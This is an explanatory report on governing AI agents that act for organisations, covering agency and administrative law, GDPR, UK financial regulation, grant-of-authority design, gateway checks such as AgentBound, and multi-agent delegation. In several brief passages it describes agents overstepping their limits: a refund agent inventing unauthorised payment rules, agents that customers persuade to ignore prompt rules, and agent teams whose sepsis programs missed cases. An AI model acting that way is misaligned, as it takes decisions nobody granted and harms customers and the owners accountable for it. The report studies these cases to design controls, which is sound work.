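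Lee, in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls developers the "shadow principals" of AI agents because they have a lasting and mostly hidden influence on agents that supposedly act for the user. Lee concludes that agency law lacks adequate tools for this problem but should be adapted rather than abandoned. A business could easily face the same problem. If the retailer rented its refund agent from a payments company that earned a fee on store credit, the agent might steer customers towards store credit.

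Desai (2026) uses agency law to identify the problems and computer science to solve them, rather than applying rules made for humans to software. In a client-server design, for example, an agent can only send requests to a company's server, and the server determines which to carry out. Desai argues that such designs address several of the problems, arguably with stronger control than the law has over a human agent.

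That is convincing for payments, because a server that blocks a £450 payment prevents a loss that the law could only compensate for afterwards. But the server would not stop the agent from promising £450 in a chat, and it would allow both the $425 and the $450 purchase. Those problems still need a legal rule about who pays, or a contract in which the supplier discloses its interests.

### Public bodies need a legal basis

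A private company can generally delegate any lawful task to anyone, or to software. But when legislation gives a power to a particular official, that official must exercise it personally unless the law allows someone else to. Lawyers call this rule *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate may not delegate."

A strict rule against delegation would stop a government from working, because no minister can decide thousands of cases a day. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), an English court accepted that civil servants may decide in a minister's name, while the minister remains answerable to Parliament. Software probably could not take the civil servant's place, because the court's reasoning depends on the decisions being made by responsible officials within a department.

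Legislation can remove doubt about whether officials may delegate decisions to computers and who answers for those decisions. Section 6A of Australia's Social Security (Administration) Act 1999 lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats each program's decision as the department head's own. However, the section does not make every rule programmed into the computer lawful.

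Under Robodebt, a debt-recovery scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019, the Australian government compared benefit claims with annual income figures from the tax office. If a person had not supplied detailed records, the system divided their annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

Suppose a man earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other half. His annual income was A$26,000, so the system would assume:

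*A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight*

It would then treat him as having earned A$1,000 in every fortnight he was on benefits, although he had earned nothing in those fortnights, and ask him to repay money he had been entitled to.

The fault was using average income to establish debts, because the law based entitlement on a person's income in each fortnight. The division was correct, and a clerk would have got the same answer. In November 2019 the government conceded that an average could not establish a debt, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, one of the people it had pursued. It had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 430,000 people.

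The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the plan did not fit the legislation. Automation still made the harm much worse, because staff had previously done more to check income with employers, while the new system left people to disprove debts themselves. But neither a more accurate algorithm nor a carefully written grant of authority signed by a minister would have given the scheme a legal basis.

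Finding out who was responsible took years. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission reported that 12 current and former officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times in total. People had designed the scheme, defended it and ignored advice about it, so none of those findings depended on treating the computer as a decision-maker.

### When a computer-made letter is not a decision

Australian courts have also considered whether a computer-generated letter contains a decision at all. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer who owed tax and interest received a letter from the tax office agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as including interest. He borrowed money and paid the lump sum. The tax office then told him that he still owed interest.

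A tax official entered details into a system that produced letters from a template, and the resulting letter went out without the official checking its final wording. The Full Federal Court held, by two to one, that the tax office had made no decision to cancel the remaining interest. The majority said that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it outwardly, and that no one had reached the conclusion expressed in the letter.

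Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal concept of a decision must reflect how governments now make decisions. This view is better for anyone who receives such a letter. Pintarich could not have known what had happened inside the tax office, and he had borrowed money because of the letter. He could not hold the government to it, although Moffatt recovered money after a chatbot's mistake.

The majority had reason to be cautious, because otherwise a software fault could cancel taxes that Parliament had imposed. But its test would be awkward for a fully automated system, in which no official reaches a conclusion about any individual case. Without a decision, a person may have nothing to challenge in court. A provision like section 6A avoids this by treating the program's output as an official's decision.

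### Caputo's lessons from administrative law

Legislatures already delegate decisions to bodies that know more than they do and may pursue different aims. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws five lessons from how American law handles such delegation. The paper is about AI systems that help govern other AI, for example by proposing when a company should run safety tests, but the lessons also apply to other decisions.

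Caputo begins with a trade-off. If legislators and courts intervene too often, they lose the benefit of an agency's expertise, but an agency without oversight may stray from its purpose. The retailer faces the same trade-off when it decides how many refunds its staff should check.

A delegation should have a specific, limited purpose. The US Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" and be especially explicit about questions of major importance. A department that let software award home-heating grants could meet this standard by telling it to pay households below a certain income, starting with the coldest homes. If the department only told it to "help people who are struggling", it would leave the software to set the policy. Caputo adds that some matters, such as critical risk thresholds or autonomous weapons, might have to stay with people or under close human direction.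 Canada's directive similarly reserves high-impact decisions for officials.

American courts enforce the intelligible principle requirement much less strictly than its wording suggests. 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court struck down laws for lacking such a principle, and it has accepted instructions as broad as regulating in the public interest. An organisation that copied the doctrine as courts apply it could delegate authority in very vague terms.

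Caputo's lesson on process applies when overseers cannot judge whether a decision is correct. Courts often lack an agency's technical knowledge, but they can check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons rather than ones invented afterwards. Caputo suggests requiring the same of AI systems and argues that tools for examining a model's internal workings could eventually provide a better guarantee than courts get from human agencies. For now this is the hardest lesson to apply, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

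Agencies also have to notify people affected by a new rule and consider their comments. This makes decisions more legitimate, and it also improves them because those people often know things the agency doesn't. If the retailer had asked customers about opened headphones, it would have quickly discovered the agent's half-price rule.

Caputo's final lesson is that it can be sensible to rely on someone more competent. The paper suggests that an AI could do the research behind a risk threshold while an accountable person accepts or rejects the result. Caputo presents all this as preliminary and accepts that administrative law often fits AI badly. Unlike the officials who make up an agency, for example, an AI system has no legal duties of its own.

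### When a score is the decision

European data protection law restricts automated decisions by private companies too. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. All three exceptions require safeguards for the person. In cases of contract or consent, these include the right to have a human intervene and to contest the decision.

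In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for companies to avoid Article 22 by having a member of staff approve whatever the software suggests. The case concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated it, the agency disclosed only the general method, calling the details a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

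The court held that SCHUFA's calculation of the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to lend. The court reasoned that the law would otherwise have a gap, because the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated, and SCHUFA, which had not refused the loan, would not have to explain it.

If a bank's loan officers refuse 990 of 1,000 applicants with low scores, the bank clearly relies heavily on the score, even though the officers technically make every decision. If they refused 600 after looking at other evidence, heavy reliance would be much less certain. The court did not set a percentage. Under its judgment, a system that an organisation describes as only making recommendations can legally be making decisions, and the supplier may be the company that answers for them.

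A £60 refund would rarely affect someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. An agent's decision to permanently bar a customer from returning goods might come closer to that threshold.

Britain has since loosened its law through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Organisations may now make most significant automated decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, if they inform people and let them obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement", so the rules would still apply if a clerk approved everything.

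In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change to the EU's text, which would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The change would make automated lending easier to justify but keep the right to human intervention.

### Existing duties or new structures

British financial regulators have relied mainly on duties that predate AI agents, and the Mills Review mostly supported that approach. According to Freshfields (2026), the review found the current framework a strong foundation but expected several parts of it to come under growing pressure as AI begins to act for firms and consumers.

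One of those parts is the Senior Managers Regime, which makes named executives responsible for particular areas of a financial firm. If the firm breaks a rule, the FCA can penalise the responsible manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, A&O Shearman expects the regime to stay as it is, with clarification of how it applies to autonomous AI.

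On 19 October 2026 the FCA published examples of good and poor practice with AI. It proposed no new rules, but it found that some firms had introduced AI tools before setting up clear governance, the National Law Review reports. Staff at these firms had no clear route for escalating problems, and governance added later left gaps in accountability. Some firms also had no formal process for approving uses of AI.

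Both sides can cite these findings. The firms already had a duty to maintain proper systems and controls, so a defender of existing law could blame poor compliance. But financial firms are among the most closely supervised companies in Britain, and some still used AI without formal approval. The general duty evidently did not lead those firms to record who had allowed a system to make decisions.

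The FCA's November guidance on agents keeps responsibility with firms and their senior managers, whether a firm builds its AI or buys it. The Paypers reports that the FCA expects firms to understand how much autonomy their systems have and what controls those systems need. The guidance also covers agents that belong to customers. A bank that receives an instruction from a customer's agent has to work out what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do, and consider whether to accept the payment.

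Here the bank is the outsider that can't see the agent's limits, the reverse of the refund example. If a customer lets an agent spend £100 a month and it tries to send £5,000, the bank needs a way to check the agent's actual authority before it pays. Existing duties make the bank responsible for its own conduct, but they don't give customers a shared way to state such limits. That is a good practical reason for the FCA's planned work with industry on delegated authority. The FCA also intends to run an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers.

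One panel of AI experts leaned further towards change. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, produced with the Boston Consulting Group in 2025, asked the international panel whether holding agentic AI accountable requires new management approaches, and 69% agreed while 25% disagreed. The organisers chose the panel, so these figures don't measure opinion in the wider field. The question was also ambiguous, and some who disagreed objected mainly to the idea of holding AI accountable at all.

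Jai Ganesh of Harman International, a technology company, argued that organisations need to define an agent's role, including what it may decide and when it must escalate. MIT Sloan Management Review adds that human workers have such limits too, but theirs are implicit and rely on judgement. Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at the airline group IAG, argued that managers already delegate to people whose decisions they can't fully predict, and remain accountable by setting boundaries and monitoring results. Some dissenters warned of "AI exceptionalism", a belief that AI is so different that ordinary management no longer applies. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai said calls for new oversight models are often a way to avoid naming one accountable person.

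Dias and Ganesh disagree less than the vote suggests. Both want boundaries, and Ganesh argues that somebody has to define them for each agent. Shah is right that a framework achieves little without a responsible person, but naming a person doesn't establish what she agreed to answer for.

### The responsibility gap

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm caused by machines that learn in use. People normally deserve blame for what a machine does only if they could know how it would behave and had control over it. But a machine that learns in use behaves according to what it has encountered since its release, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept this gap in responsibility.

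The refund agent that learned from complaints is a mild example. Nobody told it to become more lenient, and nobody could have predicted which customers would benefit. Yet its manager chose to let it learn and could have foreseen that generous refunds would reduce complaints. Deborah Johnson, in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015), argues that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on how people choose to design and use the machines. Her argument is convincing here because the manager could have capped the daily refund total or turned off the learning. It is less convincing when a carefully tested system does something no reasonable person would have expected.

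*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates blame from other kinds of responsibility, including the duty to explain what happened. Someone can owe an explanation without being at fault. The law often goes further and makes a company pay without proof of its own fault, for example when an employee's carelessness on the job injures someone. A 2024 EU directive extends liability for defective products to software, including defects that arise from what it learns after sale, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a customer whose refund was wrong.

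Another reply is that a person can volunteer to take responsibility. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), propose that someone of sufficiently high rank accept responsibility in advance for a military robot's actions. The named owner of a grant of authority does something similar. But accepting blame beforehand doesn't give a person control, and a manager who can neither limit the agent nor switch it off would be a scapegoat.

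Matthias's argument weakens Dias's comparison with human staff. A manager can't fully predict an employee either, but an employee who breaks the rules can take part of the blame. With software, that part falls on the manager or on nobody. Under the Senior Managers Regime, it can fall on nobody. If a manager took reasonable steps and the agent still caused harm, the firm may have to compensate customers, but the regulator can't penalise the manager. Most people accept the same outcome when a well-maintained machine fails.

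The argument doesn't fully support new structures either, because a written grant of authority can't make a learning system predictable. A record can show what the manager knew about the system when she approved it and which risks she accepted, and she can fairly answer for that decision. Blaming her for a system that has changed many times since is much harder to justify if nobody gave her a chance to reconsider.

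## Writing and enforcing a grant of authority

A grant of authority has to be specific if the manager who approved it is to be held to its terms. Software can then check each action against those terms. Most of the effort goes into settling questions that a team would otherwise leave to whoever configures the system.

### The parts of a grant

Every grant of authority needs an owner, a named person who is accountable for it. The owner can be someone other than the person who grants it. At the retailer, the customer service manager runs refunds and the finance director controls the money. The director could therefore grant the authority and the manager could own it.

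The grant then lists the decisions the agent may make and the decisions reserved for people. The retailer's AI refund agent was able to invent a half-price rule for opened headphones, and £15 goodwill payments for late parcels, because nobody had reserved either decision. No list of reserved decisions can be complete, so a grant also needs a default for decisions it doesn't list. The safest default is to send them to a person.

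Limits should apply both to each case and to the total across cases, because a limit per case caps the damage from one mistake but not from repeating it. The limit on the total matters more for software than for a clerk, because software can repeat a mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices.

Escalation triggers determine which cases go to a person, and the grant should name who receives them and how soon that person must respond. The agent has to keep enough evidence for someone to reconstruct a decision months later, including which version of the agent made it and which terms applied. An expiry date makes someone decide whether to renew the grant, which could otherwise last for years through neglect. Revoking authority should be easier than granting it, because weekend staff may need to stop the agent at once, while restarting it can wait for the finance director.

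### A grant for the refund agent

The retailer's original rule was "Refunds up to £200 within 30 days". A full grant might look like this:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Granted by | Finance director |
| Owner | Customer service manager |
| Decisions covered | Paying refunds on unused goods bought in the previous 30 days, and refusing requests made later than that |
| Decisions reserved for staff | Opened or faulty goods, goodwill payments, store credit, suspected fraud, and any promise outside these terms |
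| Limit per case | £200, including delivery charges |
| Daily limits | £75,000 in total, with no more than £20,000 of it on refunds above £100 |
| Escalation | The refunds team answers within one working day if a request falls outside these terms, a customer makes a third claim in 90 days, or the agent has reached a daily limit |
| Evidence | Order, amount, reason, and versions of the agent and the grant, kept for two years |
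| Expiry | 30 June 2027 |
| Changes that end it early | A new tool, a new underlying model, or a fall of more than a quarter in the share of requests passed to staff |
| Who can revoke it | The owner or the finance director; duty staff can suspend the agent, and only the finance director can restart it |
| If the agent stops | Staff take requests in order of arrival, starting with the oldest |

Suppose the agent normally pays out £60,000 a day, including £12,000 on refunds above £100. One morning it receives 500 false claims for £190 each, a total of £95,000. With only the overall limit of £75,000, it could pay 394 of them, or £74,860, before stopping, and honest customers would then have to wait for staff. The second limit, on refunds above £100, stops these payments after 105 claims, at £19,950. A fraudster who learned of that limit could claim £99 at a time instead, and only the overall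 limit would then apply.

The table answers all six questions in the coverage test and fits on one page. The retailer could file it under ISO/IEC 42001 as the record of the agent's intended use.

### Recording the reasons for a grant

A one-page grant doesn't record why the limit is £200, so a later proposal to raise it to £300 is hard to judge. Buiting designed the Delegation Governance Architecture to produce a fuller record. In this process, an organisation first sets the outer boundary of what it could delegate, including actions it will never delegate and changes that must trigger a review. It then classifies each action within that boundary as permitted, escalation-required or prohibited, and decides how to monitor and enforce those classes. Finally, it reviews the arrangement when evidence or a change calls for it.

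The monitoring step can narrow the grant. If the organisation can't observe whether an action meets its conditions, it has to reconsider delegating that action. The refund grant has this weakness, because it covers only unused goods and the agent may have only the customer's word that they are unused. The retailer would have to either make the agent wait until the warehouse had inspected the return or drop the condition.

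The results go into a versioned record called a Delegation Decision Artefact. It contains the boundary, the authority granted and the monitoring arrangements, along with the evidence and assumptions behind them. Each new version also includes what prompted the review and what changed. Under the architecture, formal approval stays with whoever already has that power in the organisation.

Buiting tried the underlying idea on a proposed system of four agents that would manage documentation at CGI, the IT services company in the case study. This exposed gaps in the original plan, which had not specified, for example, a separate boundary for each agent or what would trigger a review. It did not test the full architecture, which nobody has run on a live system.

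Six CGI practitioners also answered a questionnaire. On a scale of 1 to 5, they gave an average of 2.7 for how ready current processes were to govern AI agents, and 2.8 for how clear it was who would answer for an agent's unapproved decisions. These questions were about the problem, not Buiting's design. Only three practitioners discussed the design, in a session that only had time for a shortened version. One of them said that such a framework "should have been created three years ago". This is reasonable evidence that practitioners see a need, but very weak evidence that Buiting's architecture meets it.

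Buiting found another obstacle in CGI's organisation. The architecture needs people to write each system's specification, monitor the system against it and approve the authority. CGI had staff with related jobs, but none was responsible for any of these tasks.

### When practice differs from the written grant

An accurate record of a decision may not reliably show who makes decisions. In *The Authority Resolution Framework* (August 2026), Shariff gives the example of a company where a regional director must approve discounts above 10%. A new director takes over, but sales staff keep consulting the previous one, whom they trust. The software may also still list the previous director as the approver. Sales may calculate the 10% from the list price while finance uses the net invoice price, so they disagree about which discounts need approval.

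Shariff's remedy is to describe each piece of authority in a way that holds across five areas: people's roles and influence, business vocabulary, formal processes, software permissions and the outside world. The description states who may act, what they may do and to what, in which part of the business, and on what basis. The refund grant likewise has to specify whether its £200 limit includes delivery. A coat that cost £198 plus £4.95 for delivery is within the limit only if delivery is excluded.

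The description's sixth element, the "DNA-Coefficient", measures the gap between authority on paper and authority in practice. Shariff would estimate it from decision logs, patterns in staff meetings and messages, and interviews. Business, technical and governance staff would each have to confirm a score before anyone used it. Shariff proposes the measure but says it still needs validation, and has not yet run the planned pilot.

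The retailer may not need such an elaborate measure for the agent itself. The agent's log records every payment, so a £15 goodwill payment would stand out because nothing in the grant covers it. Shariff's method could be more useful for the people who control the agent. On paper, the finance director may have the sole right to change its limits, while in practice a developer edits them whenever the sales team asks. Shariff proposes a separate audit of who controls an agent's design and permissions, which would look for this kind of discrepancy.

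### Turning the terms into rules for software

Staff can interpret a written grant, but a payment system needs exact rules. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a standard file format for such rules. Each card has ten sections, including ones on the system's scope, its rules, the events it must log and how the card may change. Every rule has one of three effects: allow, deny or require escalation. An exception needs a named approver, a justification and a time limit. Because the card is a text file with version numbers, an auditor can compare two versions and see what changed.

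One example card is for an agent that makes payments at a British bank. It allows a payment of up to 2,000, presumably in pounds, if the customer has passed identity checks, the risk score is below 0.70 and the recipient is not new, among other conditions. The agent must escalate any payment with a high risk score and any payment of 1,000 or more to a new recipient. It may not pay anyone on a sanctions list.

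Turning a policy into rules like these can expose gaps that a reader might miss in ordinary prose. None of the rules Mavračić prints covers a low-risk payment of 500 to a new recipient, which is too small for escalation but fails a condition for approval. They also don't cover a low-risk payment of 2,500 to a familiar recipient. The paper prints only a selection of the rules, so the full card may cover both cases. If it doesn't, the outcome would depend on the software's default.

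Mavračić provides a program that checks cards for errors, such as an end date before the start date or a rule with an unknown effect. The paper doesn't describe a check for cases that no rule covers. Example cards for banking, medical triage and military planning all passed, which suggests that one format can suit very different fields. Mavračić doesn't report testing whether agents comply with their cards.

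Mavračić's design allows the agent to read and apply its own card. A card enforced only this way is much like an instruction in a prompt, which a persuasive customer may get the agent to ignore. The design also allows a separate gateway to apply the rules, which is safer for payments.

### Checking each action outside the model

A gateway of this kind needs to check more than access. In *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (June 2026), Kaul, Lan and Gupta, two of whom work at eBay, describe a design called AgentBound. They give the example of a refund that an agent has access to issue but that may need a manager's approval.

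Suppose a customer making her third claim in 90 days asks for £150 back on a coat. AgentBound would handle the request as follows:

1. The agent proposes the refund, and AgentBound puts the proposal into a standard form that includes the operation, the amount and the circumstances.
2. The first check covers the agent's access and spending limit. The amount is under £200, so the verdict is "permit".
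3. The second check applies rules that the owner has written and signed, which Kaul and colleagues call a behavioural constitution. A third claim in 90 days needs a person's approval, so the verdict is "review".
4. The third check uses a description, supplied by the payment system, of what the action will change and whether anyone can undo it. Refunds of this size are routine there, so the verdict is "permit".
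5. AgentBound combines the three verdicts and sends the case to a member of staff.
6. The agent signs a record of the decision, and AgentBound countersigns it.

The checks are independent, and the strictest result wins:

*final verdict = strictest of (permit, review, permit) = review*

Conditions attached to the verdicts add up, so an approval required by one check still applies when the others permit the action. A single "deny" blocks the action. If the customer had asked for £450, the first check would have returned "deny", and a member of staff could not have released the payment by approving it unless someone with the power to change the limit had done so first.

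The signed record identifies the exact version of every rule that applied, so an auditor can later run the same request through those rules and check that the verdict is the same. The record is much stronger evidence than an ordinary log, which may record only that the agent paid £150. But it does not show whether the customer told the truth about the coat.

For agents that work without supervision for long periods, Kaul and colleagues separate lasting authority from the power to act. The owner signs a standing delegation with a maximum scope and an expiry date, but the agent can't act on it directly. At the start of each work cycle, AgentBound uses the delegation to issue a short-lived credential tied to the latest version of the owner's rules. If the retailer's manager lowered a limit in those rules on Monday evening, the new limit would apply from the next cycle. But a looser escalation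 rule would take effect just as quickly, without anyone reviewing the grant, so the retailer would need to re-authorise the grant after some edits.

Daily limits are harder to enforce because AgentBound checks one action at a time. It would need the day's running total with each request, and even that could fail when requests arrive together. Suppose £150 of the day's allowance is left and the agent proposes two £120 refunds at the same moment. Both pass if the software compares each with the same £150. The payment system can prevent this by reserving £120 during the first check.

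Kaul and colleagues have not yet reported any results. They have specified a benchmark whose main safety measure is the escape rate:

*escape rate = violations executed ÷ total violations*

If testers proposed 200 refunds that broke the rules and AgentBound let six through, the escape rate would be 3%. The planned evaluation would run every test with the access check alone, then with each of the other two added, and finally with all three, to measure how much each check contributes. It would not test whether owners write good rules, because the benchmark supplies the rules and the correct answers.

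The design also has limits that testing can't remove. It protects only against actions that pass through it, and it relies on nobody stealing the signing keys. Kaul and colleagues state that it does not prevent people from manipulating the model, although it can block a resulting action.

### Passing authority from agent to agent

A refund agent might use other agents to read complaint letters, look up orders or examine photographs of damage. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a February paper from Google DeepMind, proposes that authority should narrow at each step in such a chain, with each agent passing on only the access that the smaller task requires. This resembles Ibrahim and Li's access scheme, where the agent that reads letters can't make payments.

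Limiting the authority passed on in each delegation does not by itself limit the combined total. Suppose the refund agent shares a day's work among four copies of itself and gives each copy the £75,000 daily limit. No copy has more authority than the original, but together they can pay out £300,000. To keep the total within £75,000, the agent must divide the allowance among the copies, or all four must draw on the same running total. Tomašev and colleagues recommend writing permission rules as code, partly so that organisations can check the combined effect of many grants before using them.

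How much authority to delegate depends partly on how far the result can be undone. Sending an email calls for stricter control than drafting one because a sent email can't be taken back. Whether a refund decision is reversible also depends on whose loss counts. The retailer can easily correct a wrong refusal by paying the next day, but it may never recover a refund it paid by mistake. A customer who gives up after a wrong refusal never gets her money, so she would not consider that decision reversible.

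Verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result, also matters. Tomašev and colleagues would make it a condition of delegation. If nobody can check a task's outcome, the agent should divide the task until each piece can be checked. A summary of a complaint letter divides well, because software can compare the order number, date and price with the retailer's records. A judgment of whether the customer sounds honest remains hard to check however finely the agent divides it.

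Long chains also make it harder to determine who is responsible for a mistake. Under the proposal, each agent is accountable for everything it took on, including the parts it handed to others. At certain points, which the paper calls liability firebreaks, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a person for new authority. Because software can't be legally liable, the first option works only if a company accepts liability for the agent. The second also works within a single company, but it causes a delay.

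These are design proposals, and the paper reports no experiment to test them. It also acknowledges that the checks take time and computing power, and suggests that short, low-risk tasks could skip them.

### Making one agent responsible for the result

If every agent has a narrow task, each may do its part correctly while none checks the whole. When people in a group leave a problem for one another to deal with, psychologists call it diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for this effect in teams of AI agents in *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026).

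In their main experiment, agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 per patient and discharge cost $500. The instructions called for catching at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost to $1,000. Both were impossible together. Among 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, at an average cost of:

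*(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445*

The agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Srinivasan and colleagues compared one agent working alone with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. They ran most versions of the experiment about 30 times on each of five Anthropic models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two.

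Naming one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to edit any part of it, was the most useful single change. It raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. A written safety specification from the project manager added 15 points, and the two together added 32. Telling all eight programmers that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work.

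The records of the agents' work suggest why the lead helped. About three quarters of the improvement was associated with whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. Those steps explained only 6% of the written specification's effect, which probably came from making the programmers more cautious. These shares are less certain than the scores because another AI model classified the agents' behaviour.

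The safety lead alone helped some models more than others, and in a second task, building a news recommender, diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap than in the first. Combining the lead with the specification was the most reliable remedy in both tasks. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so other companies' agents may behave differently.

The safety lead succeeded with unusually broad authority, which seems to conflict with the advice to narrow authority at every step. The retailer might try to reconcile the two by letting one agent inspect all the others' work and suspend payments, but not make them. That would be much safer than giving the agent full access, but the experiment doesn't show that it would work as well, because the lead there could both find and fix problems. Such an agent also wouldn't replace the human owner. It could notice that the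 team was paying false claims, but the customer service manager would still be responsible for them.

### Knight Capital and limits set in advance

Stockbrokers have worked under compulsory limits on automated decisions for more than a decade. On 1 August 2012 a fault at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, or SEC (2013), staff had installed new code incorrectly, which set off a defective old function that could not detect when an order was complete.

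When the orders stopped, Knight held a net $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold a net $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions. The loss nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

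The SEC had adopted its market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, two years earlier. According to a legal alert on Mondaq, the rule requires brokers with market access to have controls that address erroneous orders and orders above preset limits on total credit and capital. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over these safeguards, so it can't simply rely on those in a customer's trading software. In October 2013 Knight agreed to pay $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings, to settle the SEC's first case under the rule.

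Knight's failure was partly one of enforcement, because it had set firm-wide capital thresholds but its controls could not stop orders that exceeded them. The account that received the faulty trades was not connected to the automated controls on the firm's total exposure. Similarly, the retailer's £75,000 limit would have no effect if it appeared only in the grant and the payment system kept no running total.

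The SEC also criticised Knight for mostly listing its controls and confirming that they worked as intended, without asking what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them. An escalation trigger needs a recipient who knows that the message requires a response.

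The market access rule is a good precedent for grants of authority because it limits what a trading system may commit, however the system reaches its decisions. A broker using an AI agent needs the same kind of limits as one using simple code. The rule is a weaker argument for a similar law covering refunds. The law firm Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* explains that the rule also protects other firms and the market itself. Most of the cost of a refund agent's errors, however, falls on the retailer that chose to use it.

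### Why limits on judgement are harder to write

Spending is easy to limit because every payment uses the same unit, payments add up, and the payment system already records them. Judgements about whether a claim is genuine are harder to limit because there is nothing comparable to measure, and two experienced staff could disagree about the same letter.

The retailer can replace part of the judgement with a fact, as the grant does by sending a customer's third claim in 90 days to staff. But rules like this flag some honest customers and miss some dishonest ones. A loyal customer who orders every shirt in three sizes and returns two will soon trigger the rule, while someone making a first false claim will not.

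Comparing the agent's decisions with an independent record often works better. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. Such a control would have exposed the fault without anyone having to judge what a sensible trade looked like. The retailer could similarly compare refunds with the parcels its warehouse has received, which would stop the agent from refunding a coat the customer had kept. This doesn't help when a customer claims a parcel never arrived, because there is nothing to return.

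Some cases will still require judgement after the retailer has used all the available facts. The retailer can reserve these cases for staff, or delegate them to the agent and accept that it will sometimes be wrong. If the retailer delegates them, a monetary limit caps its losses from the agent's bad judgement but doesn't improve that judgement.

Financial limits don't protect customers from wrongful refusals. An agent that wrongly refused all 2,000 requests in a day would spend nothing and so stay within every financial limit in the grant. The retailer would need another trigger for staff review, such as a refusal rate well above normal.

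## Deciding how much authority to give

Cost is one factor in deciding whether to reserve a type of case for staff or delegate it to an AI agent. Delegating is worthwhile if the agent's extra errors cost less than the staff time it saves.

Under the retailer's grant of authority, only staff can decide refunds on opened goods. Suppose the commercial director has now set a policy of giving a full refund if the item works and nothing is missing. The retailer wants to know whether its AI refund agent could apply this policy using customers' photographs and descriptions.

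### The break-even error rate

The comparison needs four numbers:

- *p*, the share of requests the agent gets wrong
- *h*, the share that staff get wrong
- *L*, the loss from each error
- *c*, the cost of having a member of staff handle a request

If the agent decides, each request costs the retailer *p × L* on average. If staff decide, it costs *c + h × L*, because the retailer pays for their time and they also make mistakes. Delegation is therefore cheaper when:

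*(p − h) × L < c*

Staff time costs £2 a request and an error costs £80. If staff get 2% of requests wrong, the break-even error rate is:

*p = h + c ÷ L = 0.02 + 2 ÷ 80 = 0.045, or 4.5%*

If the agent made 45 errors in 1,000 requests, those errors would cost £3,600. Staff would make 20 errors, costing £1,600, and their time would cost another £2,000, which brings the total to the same £3,600. The agent can therefore make more than twice as many errors as staff before delegation costs more.

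The threshold depends heavily on the cost of each error. If each error cost £400, the threshold would fall to 2.5%, and the agent could be only slightly less accurate than staff. The threshold also rises with the staff's error rate, so a retailer that has never measured that rate can't calculate the threshold.

### Estimating the error rate from a trial

The retailer doesn't know the agent's true error rate, so it runs a trial. The agent proposes a decision on each of 300 requests, staff make the actual decisions, and comparing the two shows that the agent got nine wrong. That is 3%, but the agent may have been lucky.

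Bayesian statistics offers a way to allow for luck. The retailer starts with a view of how plausible each possible error rate is, called a prior, and the trial makes the rates that fit its results more plausible. A flat prior treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely at the start. It has the same effect as adding two imaginary cases to the trial, one of them an error, so the average of the updated estimates is:

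*(9 + 1) ÷ (300 + 2) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3%*

The calculation also gives a 95% chance that the true rate is below about 5.2%, and a 13% chance that it is above the 4.5% threshold. The retailer should delegate if it goes by the average, but not if it wants to be 95% sure that delegation is cheaper.

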